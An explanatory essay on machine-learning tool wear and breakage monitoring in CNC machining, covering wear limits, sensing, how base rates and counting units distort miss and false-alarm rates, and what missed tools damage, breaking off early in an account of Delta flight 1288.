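# Missed tool wear and false alarms in machine-learning tool monitoring: costs, reliability requirements and the choice of classifier

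## How cutting tools wear and break, and how machines monitor them

Machining shapes a part by cutting material off a solid block, bar or casting. In turning, the workpiece spins and a tool with one cutting edge moves along it. In milling, the cutter spins and its several edges cut the workpiece in turn. In drilling, a spinning tool advances along its axis to make a hole. Many tools carry inserts, small tips of a hard material such as tungsten carbide, so that a shop can replace a worn edge and keep the holder. On a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a program drives all these movements, usually behind closed guards, and one operator may look after several machines.

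Cutting wears out tools, and sometimes breaks them, without anyone seeing it happen. A tool monitor infers the state of a cutting tool from sensor signals during machining; engineers call the field "tool condition monitoring". A monitor can pass a worn or broken tool as good (a miss) or raise an alarm on a good tool (a false alarm). Companies have sold monitors that use simple rules since the early 1990s. Researchers have tried machine learning for about as long. *Metacognitive Learning Approach for Online Tool Condition Monitoring* (Pratama, Dimla and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1997 survey that found at least 40 publications on neural networks for the task.

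### Wear, chipping and breakage

The flank is the face of the tool that rubs against the surface it has just cut. The rubbing wears a flat band into the flank. Engineers call the width of this band flank wear (VB) and measure it in micrometres or millimetres. As Pratama and colleagues describe, a wider band increases the contact area and heat and leaves a worse surface on the part. The hot chip can also wear a crater into the face it slides over, and a deep crater can make the cutting edge collapse.

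The flank wear band is rarely even, so its reported width, VB, depends on how it is measured. *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* (2026) gives VB for twelve turning tools as the mean of eight microscope readings spread along the edge. The public milling dataset PHM2010 instead gives the largest value found on any of the cutter's three edges. The same tool could therefore be within a wear limit by one measure and over it by the other.

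Textbooks draw flank wear against cutting time as a curve with three stages: a short period of fast wear, a long period of slow, steady wear, and a final period of rapid wear. This shape is common, but real tools follow it only loosely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, plotted the PHM2010 data, in which three cutters each made 315 passes over hard stainless steel at the same speed, feed and depth. All three show the stages, but at different times. Two cutters reached 0.08 mm of flank wear by passes 16 and 18, and the third only at pass 69. The twelve turning tools, however, wore along an almost straight line.

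The rate of wear also depends heavily on cutting conditions. In turning tests on a titanium alloy, reported in *Tool Wear Prediction in Ti-6Al-4V Machining through Multiple Sensor Monitoring*, flank wear grew almost three times as fast at depths of cut of 1 and 1.5 mm as at 0.5 mm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) warns that in face milling, a 10% change in cutting speed may roughly double or halve a tool's life. A count of parts or minutes is therefore a rough guide to the state of any one tool, which is much of the reason for monitoring it.

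Breakage is the sudden fracture or chipping of the cutting edge, which can lose anything from small chips to the whole tip. Yin and Ko (2024), in *A review and benchmark study of tool state recognition*, write that breakage makes the measured VB jump at once to a level close to failure, unlike gradual wear. They say the danger is greatest early in a tool's life, when badly chosen cutting settings can break a fresh edge, and late in its life, when the forces on a worn edge grow quickly. Hard workpieces, brittle tools and chatter (a self-reinforcing vibration between tool and workpiece) also cause breakage. Because breakage comes at random and without warning, a monitor has to catch it within moments, whereas it can follow the trend of wear over many parts.

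### What the wear limits mean

A wear limit is the flank wear at which a tool counts as worn out. The most commonly quoted limit, 0.3 mm, comes from the ISO test standards, which also give other limits.

| Standard | Operation | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3685, 1977 edition | Turning | VB of 0.3 mm, or a crater 0.18 mm deep at a feed of 0.4 mm per revolution |
| ISO 8688, part 1 (1989) | Face milling (flat surfaces) | Uniform VB of 0.35 mm |
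| ISO 8688, part 2 (1989) | End milling (slots and shoulders) | VB of 0.3 mm |

The turning figures come from ISO (1977), an edition since withdrawn. The face-milling figure comes from ISO's *Tool life testing in milling* (1989), and the end-milling figure from that standard's second part, ISO (1989). Some turning tests, including the titanium study, use 0.6 mm at the widest point of the band. The figures are still in use. ISO confirmed its end-milling standard in 2022, and *Enhancement of Cutting Performance of Ceramic Tools*, from December 2025, takes 0.3 mm as the point of tool failure.

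These limits mark the end of a laboratory test. They let laboratories compare tools, materials or cutting fluids on equal terms, and ISO's *Tool-life testing with single-point turning tools* (1993), the current turning standard, includes a note that it is not an acceptance test. The limits were chosen to suit testing, not any particular part. A limit set too high uses more material and time than the result justifies, while one set too low may end the test during the fast early wear and give an unreliable result. ISO notes that in a workshop, a tool's useful life usually ends when it no longer produces the desired size and surface quality. A rough cut that leaves metal for a later pass may tolerate more than 0.3 mm of wear, while a finishing cut to a tight tolerance may go wrong well before that.

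Research papers also set their own wear limits. Chen and colleagues count wear as "severe" from 0.13 mm, less than half the common ISO figure. They chose their limits so that every tool would provide examples of each class, and they state that the classes do not correspond to the ISO criterion. A high score for detecting "severe" wear is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit used.

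### Looking at the tool, or listening to the cut

Direct methods measure the tool itself with a microscope, camera or laser. For example, *A Novel Tool Condition Monitoring Technique of Determining Insert Flank Wear Width* (2025) uses the laser tool setter already mounted on a milling machine to measure the inserts of a face mill. Direct methods are accurate, but they generally require cutting to stop, and cutting fluid and chips obstruct cameras. Kelly and O'Donnell point out in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Tool Condition Monitoring* that a shop that checks tools between operations learns of a broken tool only after the operation is over.

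During the cut, indirect sensing measures something that changes as the tool wears. A blunt edge needs more force, so force sensors measure the cut most directly, but they are expensive and restrict the size of the workpiece. Accelerometers, which measure vibration, are cheaper and easier to mount. Acoustic emission sensors pick up very high-frequency sound that travels through the metal as it deforms and cracks. Yin and Ko say the main advantage of these sensors is that the relevant frequencies lie far above the noise of the machine, but Dreyer, Carrino and colleagues (*In production system for tool wear prediction using multi-sensor time series*, 2026) found them more exposed to unrelated sounds than accelerometers. A monitor can also read the current or power that the spindle motor draws, which requires no sensor near the cut.

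All these signals reflect much more than wear. Spindle power in turning shows why. The cutting force is roughly

F = k × a × f

where a is the depth of cut, f is the feed (how far the tool advances per revolution) and k is the force per square millimetre of chip cross-section, which depends on the material. Power is that force times the cutting speed. Take a steel with k of 2,000 newtons per square millimetre, a depth of 2 mm, a feed of 0.25 mm and a speed of 3 metres per second: the force is 1,000 newtons and the power 3 kilowatts. Now suppose that wear adds 20% by the time the tool reaches its limit, so that the monitor reads 3.6 kilowatts. A casting that happens to have 2.4 mm of metal to remove instead of 2 mm gives the same 3.6 kilowatts with a brand-new tool. A harder batch of steel does it too. Vibration has the further difficulty that it depends on the stiffness of the machine, the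 clamping of the part and the place of the sensor.

A monitor trained at one spindle speed can fail at another. Yin and Ko recorded the vibration of healthy, worn and broken end mills at three speeds and trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on the recordings made at 2,000 revolutions per minute. It identified the tool's state correctly 99.1% of the time at that speed but only 23.9% of the time at 2,600. Guessing would have been correct 33% of the time, since the three states were equally common.

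### The rules in commercial monitors

Commercial monitors deal with this mostly by staying close to one known operation. In the late 2000s, Kelly and O'Donnell sorted the rules these monitors used into six groups.

- Fixed limits. The monitor raises an alarm when the signal goes above or below a set level. A sudden spike may mean a collision, and a signal near zero may mean that the tool is missing.
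- Limits by stage. The level changes during the operation, so that the entry into the metal, which is naturally rough, gets a wider margin than the steady cut.
- A taught envelope. The operator runs the operation once with a good tool, and the monitor stores the signal as a reference. It then scales that curve up and down to make a band, and any later signal that leaves the band raises an alarm.
- Rate of change. The monitor looks at how fast the signal moves as well as how high it is, usually together with one of the other limits.
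- Simple patterns. An alarm follows a typical sequence, for instance a large spike and then a big drop, which is what a breaking tool may produce.
- Area under the power curve. The monitor adds up the spindle power over each operation and follows the total from part to part. When it passes a set limit, the tool is due for a change.

Only the area rule is meant to detect wear, while the others detect breakages, collisions and missing tools. Spindle power was the most common signal, which Kelly and O'Donnell attribute to its low cost, easy retrofitting and easily understood link to the process.

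An engineer can explain all of these rules to an operator, and none needs examples of failed tools. But by the arithmetic above, a limit or envelope suits only one part, one material and one cutting program, and someone has to reset it when any of these changes. If the shop cannot hold conditions steady, a technician has to choose between a narrow band that stops good tools and a wide one that lets bad tools through.

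### What a learned classifier does instead

To build a learned classifier, engineers record signals from tools whose condition they have measured and label each recording with that condition. A training algorithm then finds which combinations of signal properties go with which label, so engineers don't have to write the rule by hand.

Chen and colleagues built a typical system. It takes one second of vibration data (50,000 readings) from the steady part of each cutter pass and computes 84 features that summarise the signal, such as its average strength, how spiky it is (which helps reveal chipping), and how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. Ten of these features did nearly as well as all 84. Because wear builds up over time, a small neural network takes the ten features from seven consecutive passes and gives a probability to each of three wear classes.

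A probability of this sort is a score that is higher when the signals point more strongly to a bad tool. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set value, the alarm threshold. A score of 0.4 would stop the machine if the threshold were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5. Some monitors estimate the flank wear in millimetres instead, so their threshold is a width. Chen and colleagues set a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Their system asks a person to check when the classifier's highest probability falls below 0.85 or a second classifier disagrees. They describe the 0.85 as exploratory, so they do not claim it is the best value.

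### In factories and in research

*An Open-Source, Autonomous Platform for High-Resolution Energy Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2026) reports that monitoring spindle current and power is well established in industry because it needs no extra sensor in the process. *Mondragon Unibertsitatea face-milling dataset for smart tool condition monitoring* (2025) describes external sensors as effective in research but impractical in factories because of cost, complexity and integration. Signals from the machine's own controller are easier to access in principle, but they are coarse, and many commercial controllers offer no way to extract them.

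There is no good count of the machine-learning tool monitors in use on shop floors. The nearest evidence is ICAMS's *SMART MFG Report 2025* (2025), a survey of American manufacturers that covers smart manufacturing as a whole. It found that artificial intelligence showed the fastest growth in adoption since the survey began, but most firms were still in the early stages of using it.

Chen and colleagues reached an F1-score of about 98%. The F1-score combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. But passes from the same three tools appeared in both the training and the test data, and neighbouring passes are nearly identical. When Chen and colleagues trained on two tools and tested on the third, the score fell to about 56%. Dreyer and colleagues sorted wear into five classes for a 3 mm cutter on a micro-milling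 machine. Their best model reached 73%, and they went on to examine whether it could run during production.

Methods that adapt a classifier to new conditions help. In Yin and Ko's test, one of them restored accuracy to 99.3% on the change of speed where the support vector machine had done badly, but it reached only 86.6% on a larger change, to 3,200 revolutions per minute. No method supplies data on failure, however. A production machine shuts down as soon as its tool fails, so a well-run shop records thousands of good cuts and very few bad ones.

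## What counts as a missed tool and what counts as a false alarm

When a shop makes thousands of good cuts for every bad one, the same monitor can look excellent or useless depending on how engineers count its errors. They start from four outcomes.

| Actual state of the tool | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or broken | Hit | Miss (false negative, Type II error) |
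| Good | False alarm (false positive, Type I error) | Correct pass |

Three rates follow from these counts.

- The miss rate is misses / (hits + misses), the share of bad tools that the monitor passes. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall.
- The false alarm rate is false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes), the share of good tools that set off an alarm.
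- The share of alarms that are true is hits / (hits + false alarms). Machine-learning papers call it precision.

An operator who hears an alarm does not yet know the tool's condition, so the rate the operator experiences is the share of alarms that are true.

The terms are easy to confuse. Kelly and O'Donnell borrow their measures from weather forecasting, where the "false alarm ratio" is false alarms divided by all alarms, or one minus precision. This ratio can be many times larger than the false alarm rate. Papers also differ on which class is "positive". *Tool wear monitoring using an online, automatic and low cost system* (2024) treats worn as positive and stresses recall, because passing a worn edge as serviceable costs more than rejecting a serviceable one. *Tool Breakage Detection using Deep Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) treats normal samples as positive.

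### Why accuracy misleads when breakages are rare

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. Kelly and O'Donnell use the example of a shop where tools break in 1.5% of machining operations. In that shop, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98.5% of the time.

The base rate in real production can be much lower. *A Virtual Sensor for Online Fault Detection of Multitooth-Tools* (Bustillo, Correa and Reñones, 2011) uses data from a production line for car-engine crankshafts, where one large tool carries about 230 cutting inserts. The data include 57 insert breakages in more than 30,000 crankshafts, or about 0.19%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right on about 99.8% of the parts.

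Li and colleagues trained a neural network to detect breakage from spindle current and reached 93% accuracy on a tool that the network had not seen. But about 90% of their samples were normal, so labelling every sample normal would have scored about 90%. They write that the network's errors, which made up the other 7%, were mainly on breakage samples. If the test tool had the same mix as the whole dataset, the network missed between a third and 70% of the breakage samples.

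### How many alarms are true

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of broken tools and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If 1.5% of 20,000 operations have a broken tool, that is 300 operations with a broken tool and 19,700 with a good one.

- The monitor catches 285 of the 300 broken tools and misses 15.
- It raises a false alarm on 985 of the 19,700 good tools.
- Of its 1,270 alarms, 285 are true, which is 22%.

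More than three alarms in four are false, although the monitor is right 95% of the time about good tools and about broken ones. In general, with base rate p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

There are so many more good tools than broken ones that false alarms on 5% of the good tools outnumber correct alarms on 95% of the broken ones. Catching every broken tool would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 22% to 23%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 59%.

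The same monitor gives very different results at other base rates.

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 0.19% (the crankshaft line) | 3.5% |
| 1.5% | 22% |
| 20% (for example, tools near the end of their life) | 83% |
| 67% (a test set with two bad samples for each good one) | 97% |

The last row matters because researchers often test on such mixtures. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Tool Breakage Detection Technology Based on Current Sensing*, used 40 samples of simulated breakage and 20 of normal machining. The share of alarms that are true in that mixture is a poor guide to the share in a factory. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are better guides because they don't depend directly on the mixture, but only if the cutting conditions match.

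Bustillo and colleagues built a classifier that identified 95.7% of positive cases and 98.6% of negative ones. If those rates held for every part on their line, about one alarm in nine would be true. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated aircraft-engine data. Its detector caught 98% of anomalies and raised false alarms in 3.4% of healthy windows, but only 19.6% of its alarms were true because anomalies made up just 0.8% of the data.

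A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve hides this problem. It plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. Neither rate depends on how rare breakage is, so the curve looks equally good at any base rate. A precision-recall curve plots the share of alarms that are true against the detection rate, so false alarms on a large number of good tools visibly lower it. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (Zeleny and Gawron, 2026) uses the precision-recall curve for this reason. Its data come from the broaching of ring gears, in which a toothed tool cuts the gear teeth in a stroke, and about 1% of some 10,000 strokes had abnormal vibration.

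Their results also show that precision alone is not enough. One way of scoring the strokes gave no false alarms but missed half of the abnormal strokes. Another caught 91% of the abnormal strokes, and 91% of its alarms were true.

Kelly and O'Donnell list two "skill scores" that give zero to a monitor that never raises an alarm. The true skill score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.90 for the monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The Heidke skill score compares accuracy with the accuracy expected by chance, and at a 1.5% base rate it is only 0.35 for the same monitor. They recommend the Heidke score for rare events.

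### A miss rate depends on its denominator

Wahul, Rahalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Making informed decisions in cutting tool maintenance in milling*, classified the state of a steel milling cutter from the forces it produced while cutting slots in aluminium. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new sample the class of the stored samples most like it. The classes were good, initial wear and progressed wear. The team assigned them by how far the machining had progressed and how the tool looked, without continuous measurements of flank wear.

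To reduce misses, they added slightly altered copies of their samples (data augmentation), which increased the training data from 2,726 samples to 5,426. They report that Type II error for the force along the feed direction fell from 3.04% to 0.14%.

Their confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, can be used to check the reported rates. After augmentation, the classifier labelled 8 worn samples as good, four from each grade of wear. That is 0.15% of all 5,426 samples, and the reported 0.14% appears to be the sum of two rounded entries of 0.07%. But 1,808 of the samples came from good tools, which cannot count as misses, so the miss rate is 8 out of the 3,618 worn samples, or 0.22%. The matrix for the original data gives 92 misses in 2,726 samples, or 3.37%, not the reported 3.04%.

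A larger difference appears when the question is how often the classifier put a badly worn tool in a milder class.

| Error | Original training data | Augmented training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn (either grade) passed as good, out of all samples | 92 of 2,726 (3.37%) | 8 of 5,426 (0.15%) | 0 of 543 (0%) |
| Worn (either grade) passed as good, out of worn samples | 92 of 1,818 (5.06%) | 8 of 3,618 (0.22%) | 0 of 356 (0%) |
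| Badly worn put in a milder class, out of badly worn samples | 65 of 909 (7.15%) | 57 of 1,809 (3.15%) | 9 of 186 (4.84%) |

Augmentation cut the share of worn samples classified as good by a factor of more than twenty, but it cut the share of badly worn samples classified as less worn than they were by only a little over half. For a shop that changes tools at initial wear, the second row is the miss rate. For a shop that runs tools until progressed wear, it is the third row, because a classification of "initial wear" leaves a worn-out tool in the machine.

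The two training columns also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because a nearest-neighbour classifier tested on its own training data can count the sample being classified among its neighbours. For the test column, Wahul and colleagues tuned the classifier and held back 10% of the augmented data. They conclude that tuning eliminated Type II error on the test set. No worn sample in that set was classified as good, but almost one in twenty badly worn samples was still classified as "initial wear". The held-back samples may include altered copies of training samples, a form of data leakage, and 356 worn samples are too few to establish a miss rate near zero.

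### Hard cases

An alarm for a broken tool can come too late to save the part being cut. According to *Real-time Tool Prefailure Detection in Conventional and High-Speed Milling Applications*, chipping and breakage take milliseconds and can damage the part's surface, so the system it describes looks for the crack that grows before the edge fails. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, signs of a simulated breakage appeared in the spindle current 1 to 3 seconds after the event, and their neural networks took 15 to 58 seconds to compute a result. At their spindle speed of 20,000 revolutions per minute, the tool turns 5,000 times in 15 seconds. If the machine waits for the network before it stops, the alarm may save only the next part.

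Bustillo and colleagues measure the delay in workpieces. An earlier method on the same line caught 98% of breakages, but only after 4.5 workpieces on average. When the team tuned it to respond after 2, it caught 85%. A detection rate should therefore come with a deadline for the alarm. In *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a score that counts any alarm more than a set number of time steps after the start of an event as a miss, and they note that the choice of deadline is subjective. In machining, the deadline can follow from the purpose of the alarm. An alarm meant to save the part must come before the damage, while one meant to keep bad parts from piling up need only come within a part or two.

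A tool that breaks while the monitor is giving no verdicts is a miss, although a test that scores only the verdicts leaves it out. The earlier crankshaft method needed 70 workpieces after each alarm to learn the signal of the new inserts, and it could not detect a breakage during that time. If all 57 breakages had led to such a pause, the pauses would have covered up to 4,000 of the 30,000 crankshafts, and false alarms would have added to that.

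When a monitor classifies a worn-out tool as "slightly worn", the result counts as a successful alarm if it prompts someone to check the tool, and as a miss if the machine keeps running. Training can make this kind of under-prediction more or less common.

The definition of "worn out" also affects the score. Chen and colleagues obtained an F1-score of about 56% on an unseen tool when they set the classes by measured flank wear, and 92% when they set them by pass number. Their three cutters wore at quite different rates, so a class based on pass number reflects how long a tool has cut but may not match its condition.

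If the wear limit and the alarm threshold are both 300 micrometres, a monitor that estimates 280 micrometres when the true wear is 320 has missed a worn tool, with an error of 40 micrometres. An estimate of 240 for a true wear of 290 has a larger error, but the monitor correctly passes the tool. An estimate of 310 for a true wear of 290 is off by only 20 micrometres but causes a false alarm. An error causes a miss or a false alarm only when the estimate and the true wear fall on opposite sides of the limit, so a monitor's miss rate can't be worked out from its average error in micrometres.

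If a monitor raises ten alarms on one broken tool, they count as one hit. On a good tool, they count as ten false alarms if each one stops the machine, or as one if the operator checks the tool and silences the monitor. Yang and colleagues describe scores that give less credit when several separate alarms fall on one event, but warn that this can unfairly penalise a monitor that detects the event in fragments.

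### Counting by window, by event or by tool

Most monitors judge short windows of signal, a second or a minute long. Engineers can score each window, each event (an unbroken period when the tool is bad) or each tool. Suppose a monitor follows ten tools for 100 windows each. Two of the tools break, and each is bad for its last ten windows. The monitor raises an alarm in each of the last five windows on one broken tool, raises none on the other, and raises ten alarms in a row on one good tool.

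| Unit | Miss rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 980 (1%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Event | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 in 980 good windows | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Tool | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

The false alarm rate is 1% or 12.5%, depending on the unit. Events have no natural false alarm rate, because a quiet hour has no definite number of "non-events". Engineers can instead count false alarms per shift or per thousand parts, or use the average time between them, as Bustillo and colleagues do. If the alarm had to come within three windows, the one detected breakage would also count as a miss, because its alarm came in the sixth bad window.

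A monitor with a low false alarm rate per window can still stop a large share of good operations, because each operation contains many windows. If the rate is 1% per one-second window, and errors in different windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a one-minute operation is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. In practice neighbouring windows resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster and the figure is usually lower.

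Counting by event has a weakness if a single alarm is enough to score a hit. A device that ignores the tool and raises alarms at random in 5% of windows has a 95% chance of at least one alarm during a bad spell of 60 windows. If detection is scored by event and false alarms by window, this device has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the same as the monitor in the base-rate example. Yang and colleagues tested many scores against random predictions and found that some widely used ones, including one that credits a whole event for a single alarm, gave limited protection against this kind of inflation.

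Scores by window also depend on when the abnormal period began, which is often uncertain. For one tool that Li and colleagues followed, the worker logged abnormal cutting sound from minute 46 to minute 55, but the current changed sharply only at minutes 52 to 55. A monitor that responded at minute 52 would be six minutes late by the log but on time by the current.

Counting by tool is closest to what a shop cares about, but it needs a rule for when an alarm is too early. In *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming*, Silva, Araújo and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 carbide drills with an ultrasonic microphone until each failed. They treated the first half of each drill's life as good and the last fifth as close to failure. They trained two classifiers on 16 drills at a time and tested them on the remaining one.

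- An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the signals of good tools and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new signal poorly, caught all 17 drills near failure. It also raised an alarm on 8 of the 17 while they were still good.
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learns from examples of both classes, caught only 8 of the 17. It raised a false alarm on 4.

Silva and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 47% per drill for the autoencoder, although they describe it as a reliable safety envelope. They had set its alarm threshold so that only 0.5% of the good training holes would exceed it.

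Their scoring also leaves out alarms between 50% and 80% of a drill's life. The longest-lived drill made 107 holes, and the autoencoder raised a persistent alarm from about hole 60. Silva and colleagues regard this as early detection. A shop that changed the drill at that alarm would have lost 47 holes, more than the whole life of any of the nine shortest-lived drills. The alarm would not have counted as false.

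## What a missed worn or broken tool can damage

People commonly consider misses more dangerous than false alarms because a shop whose monitor misses a worn or broken drill may not learn what it has lost for years, if ever, whereas a shop that changes a drill 47 holes too early knows its loss.

- After a miss, cutting goes on and the harm grows, whereas a false alarm ends in a stop whose cost has a limit.
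- The shop often cannot undo the harm.
- Later inspection may not find it.

All three hold in some shops and fail in others. Much depends on who or what the missed tool harms.

### The part, the machine, the operator and the user

The damage starts with the workpiece. As the flank wears, the cutting edge recedes from the surface it should cut by roughly the flank wear times the tangent of the clearance angle (the small gap angle between the flank and the workpiece). With 0.3 mm of flank wear and a clearance angle of 6 degrees, the edge recedes about 0.03 mm, which makes a turned shaft about 0.06 mm too thick or a bored hole about 0.06 mm too narrow. The worn flank can also rub against the surface and smear metal over it. If the edge breaks, it can gouge the part or leave pieces of the tool inside it.

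A missed break can also damage the machine and the next tools, because the program keeps running. If a drill snaps and leaves its carbide tip in the hole, the tap that threads the hole next will probably break too. In a milling cutter, the tooth behind a broken one has to remove the missing tooth's share of metal as well as its own, which doubles its feed. By the cutting force formula given earlier, the load on that tooth rises from, say, 1,000 newtons to about 2,000. It may then break and pass a still larger load to the next tooth. If all the teeth break, the spindle drives the bare cutter body into solid metal.

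A guard usually separates the operator from the tool, so a flying fragment can hurt someone at the machine only if the guard is open, missing or too weak when the tool breaks.

The eventual user of the part has no such protection and cannot know how it was made. This matters a great deal for the few parts whose fracture can kill, but hardly at all for most others, such as a shelf bracket with a rough hole.

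### When the harm keeps growing

Suppose a machine makes 60 brackets an hour, each worth $4, and the monitor misses a broken drill. If someone measures one bracket an hour, the shop may make up to 60 bad ones before anyone notices, a loss of $240. If a gauge checks every bracket as it leaves the machine, the shop loses one or two brackets, worth $8 at most. The gauge limits the harm from a miss just as restarting the machine limits the harm from a false alarm. When parts are cheap and every one is inspected, a missed broken drill usually costs little.

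The case for tool monitoring is much stronger where one workpiece stays on the machine for hours, or where parts are expensive and are inspected late. On the crankshaft line that Bustillo and colleagues studied, the older monitoring method reacted so slowly that even a successful detection could leave several crankshafts of doubtful quality.

When a tool breaks suddenly, much of the damage happens at once, so an alarm as late as those from Lai and colleagues' neural networks may protect only the next tool and the next part.

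Continued cutting also gives the monitor more chances to detect a worn tool. If it does so on 80% of parts, and its errors on successive parts are independent, it has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of missing the tool three times in a row. Real errors are not independent, though, because a loose sensor or a batch of soft material that hides the worn tool's extra force can cause the same miss on every part.

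### What the shop can repair

Size errors from gradual wear can often be repaired. A worn edge leaves too much metal on the part, so another pass with a fresh tool can bring a thick shaft or a narrow hole to size. A gouge is harder to repair because the shop has to add metal by welding or plating.

A worn tool can also damage the metal beneath a part's surface. In *Influence of Flank Wear on the Microstructure Characteristics*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned bars of GH4169, a nickel alloy used in aviation, with tools ground beforehand to set widths of flank wear. Heat and pressure left a layer of deformed metal with smaller grains at the surface.

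| Flank wear | Thickness of the altered layer | Average grain size in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 4.5 micrometres | 16.2 micrometres |
| 0.1 mm | 5.3 micrometres | 14.5 micrometres |
| 0.2 mm | 6.5 micrometres | 11.8 micrometres |
| 0.3 mm | 8.7 micrometres | 6.5 micrometres |

The layer thickened by 2.2 micrometres over the last 0.1 mm of wear, compared with 0.8 over the first 0.1 mm. The cutting force followed the same pattern, rising slowly up to 0.2 mm of wear and steeply after that. Missing a worn tool near the wear limit therefore does more harm per part than missing it earlier in its life. Even at 0.3 mm of wear, though, the layer was less than 0.01 mm thick. If the worn tool is used for roughing, a later pass that takes off 0.1 mm removes the whole layer, but if it makes the final cut, the layer stays on the part.

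A finishing cut removes only damage that is shallower than the cut. Researchers are still studying how well it works after a badly worn drill. Deng, Soo and colleagues (2024) rough-drilled holes in a nickel alloy with worn tools and then finished them with a milling cutter.

### Whether worn tools shorten the life of parts

A part that carries a varying load can crack and break after many cycles, even if no single load is high enough to break it. Engineers call this fatigue. The cracks usually start at or near the surface, where a worn tool does its damage.

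Childerhouse, M'Saoubi and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of machining induced surface integrity and residual stress*, milled test pieces from the titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V with new and worn tools, then bent them repeatedly until they broke. Each worn tool had already milled 100 cubic centimetres of titanium. This left flank wear of 0.13 mm on one type of carbide tool and 0.20 mm on the other, both within the 0.2 mm the paper gives as a typical manufacturer's limit. This wear shortened the test pieces' average fatigue life by 15%.

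This effect is modest. The scatter between repeated tests averaged 8% and reached 17%, and there was no loss in rolled plate loaded across the rolling direction. The tools were also still within the limit, so a monitor set to that limit would have correctly passed them.

Tools tipped with polycrystalline diamond gave the opposite result. Their edges fractured badly, with wear of almost 1 mm, but the pieces they cut lasted 40% longer on average than those cut with new diamond tools. Childerhouse and colleagues explain this by residual stress, the stress that stays locked in the metal after cutting. A blunt edge ploughs the surface and leaves it in compression, which holds small cracks closed, whereas a sharp diamond edge slices cleanly and leaves little residual stress.

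The choice of tool material affected part life more than tool wear did. Pieces cut with new diamond tools lasted 60% fewer cycles than pieces cut with carbide, so even after the 40% gain they lasted only a little over half as long. A worn tool can leave a part that lasts longer than one cut with a new tool, but no shop would rely on a fractured edge for this, because it also harms the part's size and finish.

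In steel, tool wear seems to shorten fatigue life, as expected. Li, Guo and Barkey (2011), in *Tool wear influence on surface integrity and fatigue life*, milled hardened tool steel at five levels of flank wear from 0 to 0.2 mm and report that fatigue life deteriorates as wear grows. Measurements are scarce for the nickel alloys used in engine discs. Magadanz, in *Effect of machining damage on low cycle fatigue crack initiation life*, noted that the effect on crack initiation of "white layer", a hard surface layer left by abusive machining, was not well documented. *Influence of surface anomalies following hole making operations on the fatigue performance* (2014) was still among the few studies to quantify the link between surface condition and fatigue life in such an alloy.

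The surface left by the last tool can change fatigue life by tens of per cent in either direction, and an engineer cannot predict the direction from flank wear alone. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that a given amount of flank wear shortens a part's life by a given percentage.

### What later inspection can find

A gauge or a coordinate measuring machine easily detects a missing hole, a wrong diameter or a deep gouge. If a shop checks every such feature, inspection catches these defects even when the monitor misses the worn or broken tool, so the third premise does not hold for them.

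Roughness is less reliable evidence. The usual measure, Ra, is the average height of the peaks and valleys along a line. Müller and colleagues report in *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* that some earlier studies found such measures rose steadily with wear, while others found an irregular rise. On their own turned steel bars, wear mainly steepened one side of each groove that the tool left, which an average over the whole profile can hide. Measures of slope followed wear far better, with correlations of about 0.9. An inspector who measures only Ra could therefore pass a surface that another measure would clearly link to a worn tool.

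Altered metal under the surface is even harder to find, because the part can have the right size and a smooth finish. Inspectors can look for the cracks it eventually causes, but they may have little time to do so. Childerhouse and colleagues stopped some of their tests at 90% of the expected life, searched the surface with an electron microscope and found no cracks. Cracks took almost the whole life of those pieces to start, so an inspection for cracks would have passed them until shortly before they broke.

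A crack that is there from the start leaves inspectors more time. Even so, an inspector has to see it.

### Delta Air Lines flight 1288

On July 6, 1996, a McDonnell Douglas MD-88 with 142 people on board began its take-off at Pensacola, Florida. At about 40 knots, the left engine's fan hub, the titanium disc that holds the fan blades at the front of the engine, broke apart. Pieces went through the cabin near row 37, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others. The crew stopped the aircraft on the runway.

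The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the fracture to one of the hub's 24 tie-rod holes, which Volvo had drilled in 1989 for the engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney (*Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288*, 1998). Each hole was 74 mm deep and 13 mm wide. Chips jam easily in such deep, narrow holes, so an earlier process had withdrawn the drill about every 5 mm to clear them. In February 1988 Pratt & Whitney approved a drill that pumped coolant through its core and made the hole in a single plunge. It classed the change as "insignificant" because later steps would remove at least 0.25 mm from the wall of the hole, which in its experience also removed any drilling damage.

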